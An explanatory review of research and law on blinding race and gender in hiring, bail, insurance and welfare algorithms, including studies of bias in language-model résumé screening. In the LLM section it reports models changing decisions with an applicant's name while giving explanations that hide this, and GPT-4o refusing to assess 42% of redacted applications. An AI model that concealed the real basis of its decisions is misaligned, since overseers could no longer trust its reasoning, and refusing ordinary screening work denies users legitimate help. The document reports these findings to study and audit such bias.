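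Among the public, average support rose to around zero for both attributes. It rose by about two points for race and by less for gender, where the initial preference was weaker. The change was clearly significant for race (p < 0.001) but only just so for gender (p = 0.048). Computer scientists and lawyers shifted by similar amounts, although the paper shows their averages only in a chart. The lawyers' shift is notable because lawyers have been among the strongest public advocates of blindness on principle.

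The passage attributed the argument to experts and said that the blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race", so some readers may have been responding to the experts' authority or the strong wording rather than just the information. Another 613 members of the public saw only numbers. They learned that the blind tool would release half of each group, while the aware tool would release between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants, depending on the version they saw. Support for the aware tool rose with the number of Black or female defendants it would release, but for race, support never reached the level among people who had read the passage.

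People seem to assume that using race would hurt Black defendants. Participants told that a race-aware tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost the same way as those told nothing. Asked whether their reason for blinding was about results or principle, only a quarter of those given no information chose results. But even people who chose principle became more open to using race after reading the passage.

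An average near zero means that people were divided or undecided, not that they had come to prefer the aware tool. Nyarko and colleagues also describe two earlier surveys. In one, of 100 online workers, 21% thought it was fair to use race, and 42% did if using it made predictions more accurate. For gender, the figures were 26% and 55%. In the other, people generally preferred a blind algorithm even when it led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail.

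## Language models that read anonymised applications

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, reads an application as ordinary text. It learns first from a huge body of general writing, then from curated examples and human preferences that train it to follow instructions, a stage called "post-training". An employer can paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the person. The model adds no exploration bonus, so blinding can change only its assessment of the applicant.

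Blinding is harder with written applications because there is no race or gender column to delete. Names, pronouns, colleges, societies, languages, places and turns of phrase can all reveal race or gender. An employer can edit the text, tell the model to ignore race and gender, or change the model's internal calculations.

### What anonymisation leaves in the text

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes steps for hiding gender. The researchers first removed names and email addresses, then gendered words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies, and then any other features that predicted gender. Finally, they removed the part associated with gender from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside a model.

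Each step of anonymisation leaves clues to protected attributes. A résumé with the name removed may still contain the word "waitress", and one with gendered words removed may still mention a netball club. Deleting everything that predicts a protected attribute would also remove useful facts about the applicant, as with proxies in tabular data.

Rewording an application with a language model can add clues to the applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave several language models 30 real job-seeker profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for German résumés. They then deleted names and contact details and merged the male and female forms of job titles. Given one résumé written for a man's name and one for a woman's, a simple classifier based on word frequencies still identified which was which about 90% of the time for GPT-4o-mini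 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 75% for a smaller open model.

The best clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered form "Fachmann". Merging "Fachmann" with its female equivalent could not hide this difference, which was in how often a gendered word appeared instead of a neutral one. The classifier did little better than chance at telling German names from Turkish ones.

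The language models, which had been given the applicants' names, introduced these clues. Applicants who use a model to write their résumé might avoid them by leaving their name out of the request.

Applicants can also reveal their ethnicity and gender through other details in their résumés. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which the researchers chose to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The models they tested inferred ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 means no errors.

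Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from just the languages listed on a résumé, but the languages revealed nothing about gender. Its F1 score for gender rose from 0.47 to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, to 0.86 with volunteering and to 0.98 with hobbies. Human readers did about as well when they had all these details. The researchers deliberately used stereotypical details, so ethnicity and gender would usually be harder to infer from real résumés.

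### Which names help an applicant

Researchers usually measure the effect of a name by giving a model the same résumé twice and changing only the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) with 14 models and about 6,000 real US job postings. The models had to decide whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the later models significantly favoured applicants with White-sounding names or men. Nine of them favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap in either comparison.

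Post-training seems to be the main reason for the newer pattern. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 US occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

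Ten of the models were available both before and after post-training. In those models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. An employer could not sensibly avoid this by using the earlier versions, because those versions barely responded to qualifications.

Blinding one of these post-trained models would therefore tend to reduce interviews for women and Black applicants, while hiding disability would help disabled applicants. In the earlier field experiments that Wang and colleagues summarise, however, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than White candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than others. A Black applicant could lose from blinding the model and still do better than with a human recruiter.

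### What happens in realistic job settings

Many tests give the model little more than a résumé and a job title. Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with such tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns and included one of four anti-discrimination instructions in every request. Averaged over the four instructions, racial gaps were at most about two points.

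The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than White ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to almost 12. Gender gaps were generally smaller and mostly favoured women.

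Meta's page included language about diversity, but the gaps remained when the researchers deleted it. The gaps also appeared when they used details from General Motors and Palantir.

Selectivity probably explains part of the change. In the simple test, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few people were near the cut-off. With Meta's details, the two models with the largest gaps were Mistral, which accepted 40%, and Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 54%. The other two still accepted about 80% and had gaps of 2 to 4 points. When nearly everyone passes, a test can miss a preference that would matter a lot if interviews were scarce.

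Asking commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning first made the racial gaps much smaller, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by almost four points. When the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of about five to eight points returned.

The instructions against discrimination did not work reliably. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found the same in Japan, where five models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, which was not a significant change. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

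Reading a model's explanations is not a dependable way to check for bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. The model gave plausible reasons for both decisions. For one résumé, it judged that the candidate's government experience would transfer to the company when one name was used, but cited the same experience as a reason for rejection when the name was changed.

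*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same résumés and found gaps of about three to five points in favour of women and Black candidates. The models' reasoning rarely mentioned this preference. In other cases it did cite gender or race, so monitoring the reasoning catches some of the problem.

### Do scores still differ without names?

In the Japanese study, removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender gap. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions were identical apart from the name. The result shows that the name caused the gap in that experiment, but not that anonymisation would close the gap between real men and women, whose résumés differ in other ways.

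Redaction also caused a practical problem. When a privacy filter replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications.

In a more demanding test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. With names on the résumés, the gaps had been 11.6 points for Mistral and 10.3 for Gemma, so the one line restored about two-thirds of the effect in Mistral and three-quarters in Gemma.

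The Singapore résumés also produced unequal results without names, but in a different direction. Across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women did worst. When Tan and colleagues had the models compare each version with a plain résumé that omitted the personal details, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 points. When the models scored every résumé separately, the share of jobs for which a group got the top score differed by an average of 6.3 points. Asking the models for reasons raised both averages to 7.2 points, although the gaps narrowed for some models.

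These details could be relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club might suggest technical skill. To check this, the researchers changed only the stated languages, for jobs that did not ask for any particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested.

Writing style may also affect bias. *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project Based Recruitment*, a student project at Aalborg University, found that differences in style increased gender bias even in its fairer set-ups.

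An employer also needs to anonymise every application or none, because in a mixed pile some applicants would gain or lose just for having a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. Adding a name, whether a man's or a woman's, lowered one Gemini model's score for a poorly qualified candidate and raised a Claude model's score for a well-qualified one.

### Why the findings conflict

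The table compares the main experiments. The gaps are not all in the same units.

| Study | How the model could tell | Task | Who did better | Typical or largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, models since 2024 | Names | Yes or no | Black and female names, or nobody | Up to 3.0 points for race, 5.8 for gender |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated in the profile | Hiring decision | Women and Black candidates, but not disabled ones | Selected 13% and 8% more often |
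| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns | Yes or no, with company details | Black and female candidates | Up to about 12 points for race |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese first names | Score from 1 to 10 | Women | 0.16 points on the scale |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities and hobbies | Comparison and scoring | Chinese and Caucasian men | 6 to 7 points between best and worst groups |

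The age and type of model explain some of the disagreement. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a study of models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description. The models favoured White names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. An employer could still be using such a model. The post-training that changed chatbots' answers may have affected these models much less, because they do not answer questions about whom to hire.

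But the change was gradual. *JobFair* (2024) reports significant gender gaps in seven of ten models, and Hoffstedde and colleagues note that the gaps disadvantaged men in at least one industry.

Models often preferred women whether they ranked applicants or scored them. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models compare applicants, and nearly all preferred women, as did the models that scored applicants in Japan. In Singapore, however, the result depended on the format for Malay and Indian applicants. Men ranked above women from the same group when models scored résumés separately, but below them in direct comparisons.

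Which gender a model favours can also depend on what it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for them.

The Singapore results are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Developers may have trained their models to avoid disadvantaging people with Black or female names, but not people who reveal their background indirectly. This can't fully explain the results, because the line about a historically Black college was also indirect and it helped applicants. Post-training may have addressed American racial categories much more thoroughly than Malay or Indian identity in Singapore. None of these studies tests that directly.

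Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The gaps have changed direction before, so old results don't reliably predict how a new model will behave. An employer would need to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and a realistic limit on the number of interviews.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove demographic information after the model had read it. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, moving the activations along a gender direction makes the representation more "male" or more "female".

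To find the directions, the researchers used invented scenarios about people whose race and gender they knew. They averaged the activations for the Black and White versions, subtracted one average from the other, and adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They did the same for gender. While the model was reading a résumé, they then changed its activations:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the race or gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, and v·u measures how far v lies along u. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is b. Suppose the White versions average 3 along the race direction and the Black versions average −1, so b is 1. A résumé that measures 2.5 moves down by 1.5, and one that measures −2 moves up by 3. Both end at 1, and everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The researchers applied this adjustment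 to every word at every layer.

Deleting identifying words from an application works only if someone knows which words identify the applicant's race or gender. This edit acts on what the model has inferred, whether from a name, a college or a combination of hints. Instructing the model to ignore race and gender leaves the inference in place and relies on the model not to use it. The edit needs data on race and gender to find the corresponding directions in the model's activations, so it resembles methods that use a protected attribute in training but withhold it from the decision.

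The table shows how much more often each open model accepted Black than White candidates, averaged over the four instructions. Negative figures mean the model accepted White candidates more often. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
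| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit also cut the gaps between colleges on anonymised résumés to about two points or less, though Gemma-3 12B now slightly favoured Georgetown and Emory. Because the directions came from separate scenarios, this is fairly good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

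Average gaps stayed below 2.5 points in every setting, but some individual gaps were larger. Under one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate was still 5.4 points higher for women than for men.

The edit closed the gap differently in the two models. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while its rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 59% to 67% for Black candidates and from 48% to 67% for White candidates. The edit therefore changed the models' overall acceptance rates as well as the gap between groups. If the number of interviews were fixed, removing either model's preference would tend to shift interviews from Black to White candidates.

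The researchers cannot say whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates, because MMLU measures general knowledge and they had no data on which applicants would have been hired or done the job well. Li and colleagues could try to assess this using hiring yield.

Equal acceptance rates also do not prove that a model has stopped associating groups with ability. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found an internal direction that represents a person's expertise. In three small models, mentioning a user's race, gender or income could shift the model's representation of the user along this direction even when the reading level of its answers hardly changed. Steering Gemma-2 2B along the direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the share to 25%.

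Removing a single direction may leave information elsewhere in the activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests ways of switching the gender represented in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Before any change, a classifier could identify the original gender from the activations 78% of the time. Adding a gender direction raised this to 99%, while a more thorough method lowered it to 63%. But the more thorough method also reduced accuracy in identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points, and an employer would want to keep that information. These figures may not apply to moving everyone to a midpoint, which is a different operation.

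Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals. An employer that runs an open model can do it, but one that sends résumés to a commercial model has to rely on the developer to do it.

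## Alternatives to full blinding and their legal limits

A designer can use protected attributes to build a model without using them to judge anyone. Editing a language model's activations works this way, as do simpler methods for ordinary scoring models. Other methods use the attribute only to allocate places, or use no demographic data.

### Averaging the attribute out

In the school example, the blind model marked the school's graduates down slightly, even though attending the school raised everyone's chance of being hired by five percentage points. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove such proxy effects that keeps more accuracy than deleting inputs like zip codes. The employer trains an aware model and then averages its predictions over the attribute:

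h(x) = Σ f(x, d) × P(d)

Here f(x, d) is the aware model's prediction for someone with file x in group d, P(d) is the share of all applicants in that group, and Σ means adding up over the groups. Each applicant gets a weighted average of two predictions, one as a member and one as a non-member, with the same weights for everyone.

Members were 32% of the 1,000 applicants in the example, so a graduate of the school scores 0.68 × 35% + 0.32 × 25%, or 31.8%, and an applicant from elsewhere scores 26.8%. The five-point difference means the school's coefficient is back to 0.05.

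| Applicant | Aware | Blind | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, the school | 35% | 27% | 31.8% |
| Member, the school | 25% | 27% | 31.8% |
| Non-member, elsewhere | 30% | 28% | 26.8% |
| Member, elsewhere | 20% | 28% | 26.8% |

A blind model also averages the aware predictions, but it weights them by P(d | x), each group's share among people with the same file. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that this amounts to guessing each person's group. In this example, the blind model gives the "member" prediction a weight of 80% for the school's graduates and 20% for everyone else. The averaging method uses 32% for everyone, so it doesn't involve guessing anyone's group.

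The choice of model can greatly change how many members get interviews. If the employer has 200 interviews to give, the aware model gives none to members. The blind model picks from the 800 people who studied elsewhere, so about 40 of the interviews go to members if it breaks ties at random. The averaged model picks all 200 of the school's graduates, of whom 160 are members. Real models have many inputs, so their results would rarely differ this much.

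Averaged predictions no longer match the employer's record. They imply that the firm would hire 31.8% of the school's graduates, when it would actually hire 27%. If the ten-point penalty comes from biased interviewers, the method is meant to produce this mismatch. If the penalty reflects a legitimate concern of the employer's that isn't recorded in the file, the model will overrate the school. The data alone can't show which explanation is true.

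### Insurers and the missing premium

Insurers have developed the same method because European law stops them from pricing by gender. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the resulting "discrimination-free premium" as removing both the direct and the indirect effects of a sensitive attribute.

Suppose each young man costs a car insurer €1,500 a year and every other driver costs €500. A quarter of the insurer's customers are young. Men are 80% of the young customers, 40% of the older ones and half of all customers.

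If 80% of young drivers are men, who cost €1,500 each to insure, and 20% are women, who cost €500, an insurer blind to sex charges every young driver the average cost of €1,300. A young woman then pays €800 more than she costs because most young customers are men. Averaging the two sexes' costs with equal weight lowers the price to €1,000, so she overpays by €500.

The insurer's claims now average €700 per customer but its premiums only €625, so it has to raise prices by 12% to break even. Young men also have a strong reason to buy more cover, and young women to buy less. Lindholm and colleagues list this kind of adverse selection among the questions that still need work. An employer filling a fixed number of interview slots doesn't face a shortfall like this, because only the order of the scores matters.

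Averaging doesn't make groups equal either. Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which a customer's expected claims depend on a single permitted fact and the protected attribute adds nothing. The aware and blind prices are identical, and hardly anyone would call them discriminatory. Yet they fail all three of the most common tests of group fairness:

- Prices should have the same distribution in every group.
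- Prices should have the same distribution in every group among people with the same claims.
- Claims should have the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same price.

The prices fail the rule that prices must be distributed equally across groups because the groups differ in the permitted facts. Under this rule, an insurer couldn't use a permitted fact that correlated even weakly with the protected attribute among its own customers, although a rival whose customers showed no correlation could use it.

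Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* that if every customer pays exactly for their own risk, the price classes must differ in group make-up by at least a certain amount. Making the classes more alike than that means charging some customers for other people's risk. Two ways of sorting customers can also look equally balanced but need very different departures from risk-based prices to produce the same average effect on each group. Hansen and colleagues add that an insurer's current customers may differ from the population a regulator cares about. The choice of population also affects averaging, since young drivers in the example would pay €1,100 if P(d) came from a population that was 60% male.

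### When the data can't support the average

The formula needs a prediction for every combination of file and group, even combinations that barely exist. To average over gender for a graduate of a women's college, the model has to predict how a man from that college would do. A linear model assumes that the college has the same effect on the prediction for men and women. A more flexible model may produce something close to a guess. The method therefore works worst for near-perfect proxies, where blinding also did least to reduce the penalty.

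Averaging also does not remove other kinds of bias. If interviewers disliked the college itself, and not just women in general, the college's coefficient would reflect that dislike, and averaging would not remove it. Averaging also does not correct a badly chosen outcome, such as the credit overclaims that drove the racial gap in tax audits.

Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the idea to pretrial detention in New York City. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, they included race when estimating the model but left each defendant's own race out of the decision. Their two versions, "colorblinding inputs" and "minorities-as-whites", both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

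In the school example, scoring everyone as a non-member would give 35% to people from the school and 30% to people from elsewhere, which is the same ranking as averaging. The two approaches can rank people differently only when an input adds more to the score for one group than for another.

### Training a model to equalise results

Averaging removes the attribute's influence but leaves any remaining gap in place. A more ambitious approach is to train the model to close the gap. The training software uses each person's group to adjust the weights until, say, men and women are selected at similar rates. The finished model doesn't receive gender, so it can reach this target only by giving higher scores for characteristics that are more common among women.

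Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job applicants to show what can go wrong. The employer had hired purely on experience, and men had about 11 years of it while women had about five. The only other input was hair length. A standard method of this type nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men the original model would have turned down.

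They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Although the other inputs revealed little about gender, 43 applicants in the test data lost a predicted place when the researchers applied the equalising method. Five of them were women whose files looked more like a man's, and many of the applicants who gained a predicted place were men whose files looked more like a woman's.

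With separate cut-offs for each group, the employer ranks women against women and men against men, so no woman loses out for resembling a man. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given selection rates for the two groups, separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as any rule that doesn't use group membership, even when the number of places is fixed. They assume that the employer knows everyone's true chance of success.

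In tests, separate cut-offs narrowed the gap between women's and men's selection rates more than the equalising method did. In the admissions data, women's selection rate was 71.4% of men's with no correction. The equalising method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. In census income data, the equalising method lowered women's rate from 31% of men's to 29%, while separate cut-offs raised it to 53%.

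Equalising in training also gives designers a reason to add inputs that predict only gender, since these make the target easier to reach. And it can change what applicants do. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model that favours applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over those in machine learning. This puts women who chose machine learning at a disadvantage and may discourage other women from choosing it.

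### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare model

In Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for picking welfare applications to investigate, a correction seems to have moved the harm. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the model was trained on historical data with 15 data points. An employee checked each application it flagged, and the city tested the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

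Amsterdam officials followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money on their welfare model, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Tests showed bias, so the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, treat the failure as a reason to ask whether such programs can ever be fair.

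The detail about who was affected comes from a weaker source, the technology blog The Digital Speaker. Its post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that it targeted Dutch nationals and women after the city reweighted the training data.

Reweighting could well have this effect. If the city gives more weight to migrants' applications that turned out to be fine, the model lowers the scores of people with similar files, and others move up the list. But the new bias appearing after the correction doesn't prove that the correction caused it. The people who applied during the pilot may have differed from those in the historical data, and a gap can appear by chance in a short trial. Either way, testing the corrected model on old cases did not show how it would treat new applicants.

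### A quota that cost two-thirds of the yield

Li and colleagues tested a quota in their hiring data by requiring the people selected by the demographics-aware supervised-learning model to match the racial and ethnic make-up of the applicant pool. About 10% of those selected under the quota would have been hired, which is no better than the recruiters' rate, compared with close to 30% for the unconstrained models.

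They blame the timing. The firm took applications continuously, so there was no complete pool over which to apply a quota. The researchers applied it to each batch of 100 applicants, from which the firm would interview about six. Black and Hispanic applicants were 13% of the pool, and 13% of six is about 0.8, so the model picked on average one such applicant per batch. (Rounding up also explains why their overall share came to 19%.)

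Strong candidates arrive unevenly across batches. If one batch contains no promising Black or Hispanic applicant and the next contains three, the quota model interviews one from each, taking a weak candidate from the first and turning away two good ones from the second. The UCB model could pick none and then three, and the number it chose varied a lot from batch to batch.

The drop looks too large for the new group shares to explain. Compared with the unconstrained supervised-learning model, the quota moved about 17% of places from White applicants to other groups. Even if no one in those places had been hired and everyone else had done as well as before, the yield would have been about 27%. So either the batches also led to worse choices within each group, or the estimate is imprecise, perhaps because recruiters had interviewed few of the quota model's picks.

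This is therefore evidence against a rigid quota in rolling recruitment. It applies much less to a college that chooses a whole class at once, or to an employer that sets a separate cut-off for each group and lets the numbers vary from week to week.

### Methods that need no demographic data

The blind UCB model is the main alternative for an employer that has no data on race or doesn't want to use it. Under this model, Black and Hispanic applicants received 14% of interviews, compared with 19% under the quota, but its yield was nearly as high as the aware model's. An employer could also combine the model's exploration bonus with averaged predictions, which might recover some of the accuracy lost to blinding, though Li and colleagues did not test that combination.

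Some computer scientists have designed blind models to detect unfairness automatically. During training, these models give more weight to people whose outcomes they predict badly, on the theory that mistakes tend to cluster in neglected groups. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 methods, including two of these blind ones, on four datasets. One of the two blind methods gave men and women similar rates of correct and mistaken selections under a variety of conditions.

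That is encouraging, but Ghosh and colleagues measured fairness only between men and women. They also warn that it is unclear which groups such a method protects. The people it predicts badly might be a racial minority or people who changed career at 40. An organisation would need demographic data to find out, even if the model never used it.

### Using the attribute at the moment of decision

US law is strictest about methods that use a person's race or sex to decide about that person. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has also banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, but in hiring they are probably also the most clearly illegal. Courts would have to decide whether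 a résumé score counts as a test, but an employer would be unwise to assume it doesn't.

An aware UCB model is risky for a similar reason, since it adds points partly for an applicant's race. Two people with otherwise identical files would get different scores, which is close to the textbook definition of disparate treatment, even if the employer says the model rewards uncertainty and not race. Supreme Court rulings from 1979 and 1987 allow limited affirmative action plans in employment, though neither involved a scoring formula. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Court held that White, male or heterosexual workers do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. An Asian applicant who lost an interview because of the exploration bonus could sue on the same terms as a Black applicant rejected by a biased recruiter.

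*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 ruling that effectively ended race-conscious admissions, rests on the Constitution, which binds public universities, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers any institution that takes federal money. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* notes that the Court treated the two as equivalent, so the ruling also applies to private universities. The ruling doesn't directly govern hiring by private companies.

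The same article discusses whether a university may adopt a neutral policy because it will predictably increase diversity. A federal appeals court allowed this in 2023 in a case about a selective Virginia high school, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. The Justice Department takes a stricter view in its July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. It considers a neutral criterion unlawful if someone chose it as a substitute for race or sex, for example by recruiting in certain areas because of their racial make-up. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but an organisation that ignores it risks being investigated or losing its funding.

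Motive could therefore matter even for a fully blind model. A firm that adopts blind exploration to find better hires is in a fairly strong legal position. Its position would be weaker if its emails showed that it wanted more Black interviewees and had found a legal-looking way to get them, even though the model and the people it selects would be the same.

### Is training with the attribute already disparate treatment?

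Averaging and equalising both use race or sex in training only, and US courts have not settled whether that is lawful.

Yang and Dobbie argue that their algorithms respect equal protection because two applicants with the same file get the same score, whatever their race. They contrast this with ordinary blind models, which they say disadvantage minorities through proxies. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support. The Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters did well. The Court objected to discarding the results after people had taken the exam, but accepted that an employer may consider race beforehand, when designing a test that is fair to everyone.

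*Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article that predates the 2023 admissions ruling, goes further and argues that many race-conscious steps in building a model are not discrimination. Examples include checking whether the data represent everyone and reconsidering which outcome to predict. The article also argues that no applicant is entitled to the model that would have selected them, because equally accurate models can select different people. It still regards some uses of race as probably unlawful and others as legally uncertain.

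The opposing argument is that a rule can discriminate without naming a group. Lipton and colleagues point out that if race can be fully predicted from the permitted inputs, a model trained to equalise results can reproduce any racial preference without being given race. They see no reason for the law to treat such a model more leniently than one that uses race openly. Judges can also infer intent from how people were treated, and a designer's instruction to the software to select more of one group is written evidence of that intent.

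The argument that nobody is entitled to a particular model is strong for early choices, such as which outcome to predict, because they have no default. It is weaker for a constraint that a designer can switch on and off, because a rejected applicant could ask the employer to run both versions and see whether they would have got an interview without it.

Averaging is easier to defend than equalising because it is meant to stop the model from penalising people through proxies for race, and it sets no target for how many people from each group should be selected. But in the school example it gave members four times as many interviews as the blind model did, and a non-member from elsewhere might well argue that the employer chose averaging for that reason.

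Some scholars would change the rules. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, propose, among other things, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs. That would make something like averaging compulsory. Haeri and Zweig, in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, argue that a ban designed for human decision-makers should not apply to algorithms. An algorithm's decisions are explicit, so an auditor can test their fairness directly.

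They illustrate this with an invented employer whose best female candidates stand out for their grades and whose best male candidates for their experience. A single blind model, trained mostly on men, classifies 97% of men and 64% of women correctly. Separate models for each sex classify everyone correctly. They would not be perfectly accurate on real data, and small groups often have too few cases to train their own model. The proposal also assumes that someone will carry out the audits.

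### Disparate impact after 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases as low a priority as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most of its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations it funds.

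Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and only Congress can take it out. Even if the employer shows that its method is related to the job, workers can win by identifying an alternative that works as well, has less unequal results, and was rejected by the employer. An averaged model or a blind exploring model might be such an alternative. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* argues that plaintiffs are in the best position to produce these alternatives, if they can get the data to test them. It also suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap how much an input may act as a proxy for a protected attribute.

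*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent private case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates, but the rulings mean that a vendor can be sued over its model's results even if the model leaves out race and age.

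Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring and other job decisions, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The law separately forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It is less clear whether an employer may still use zip codes for other purposes, such as estimating a commute.

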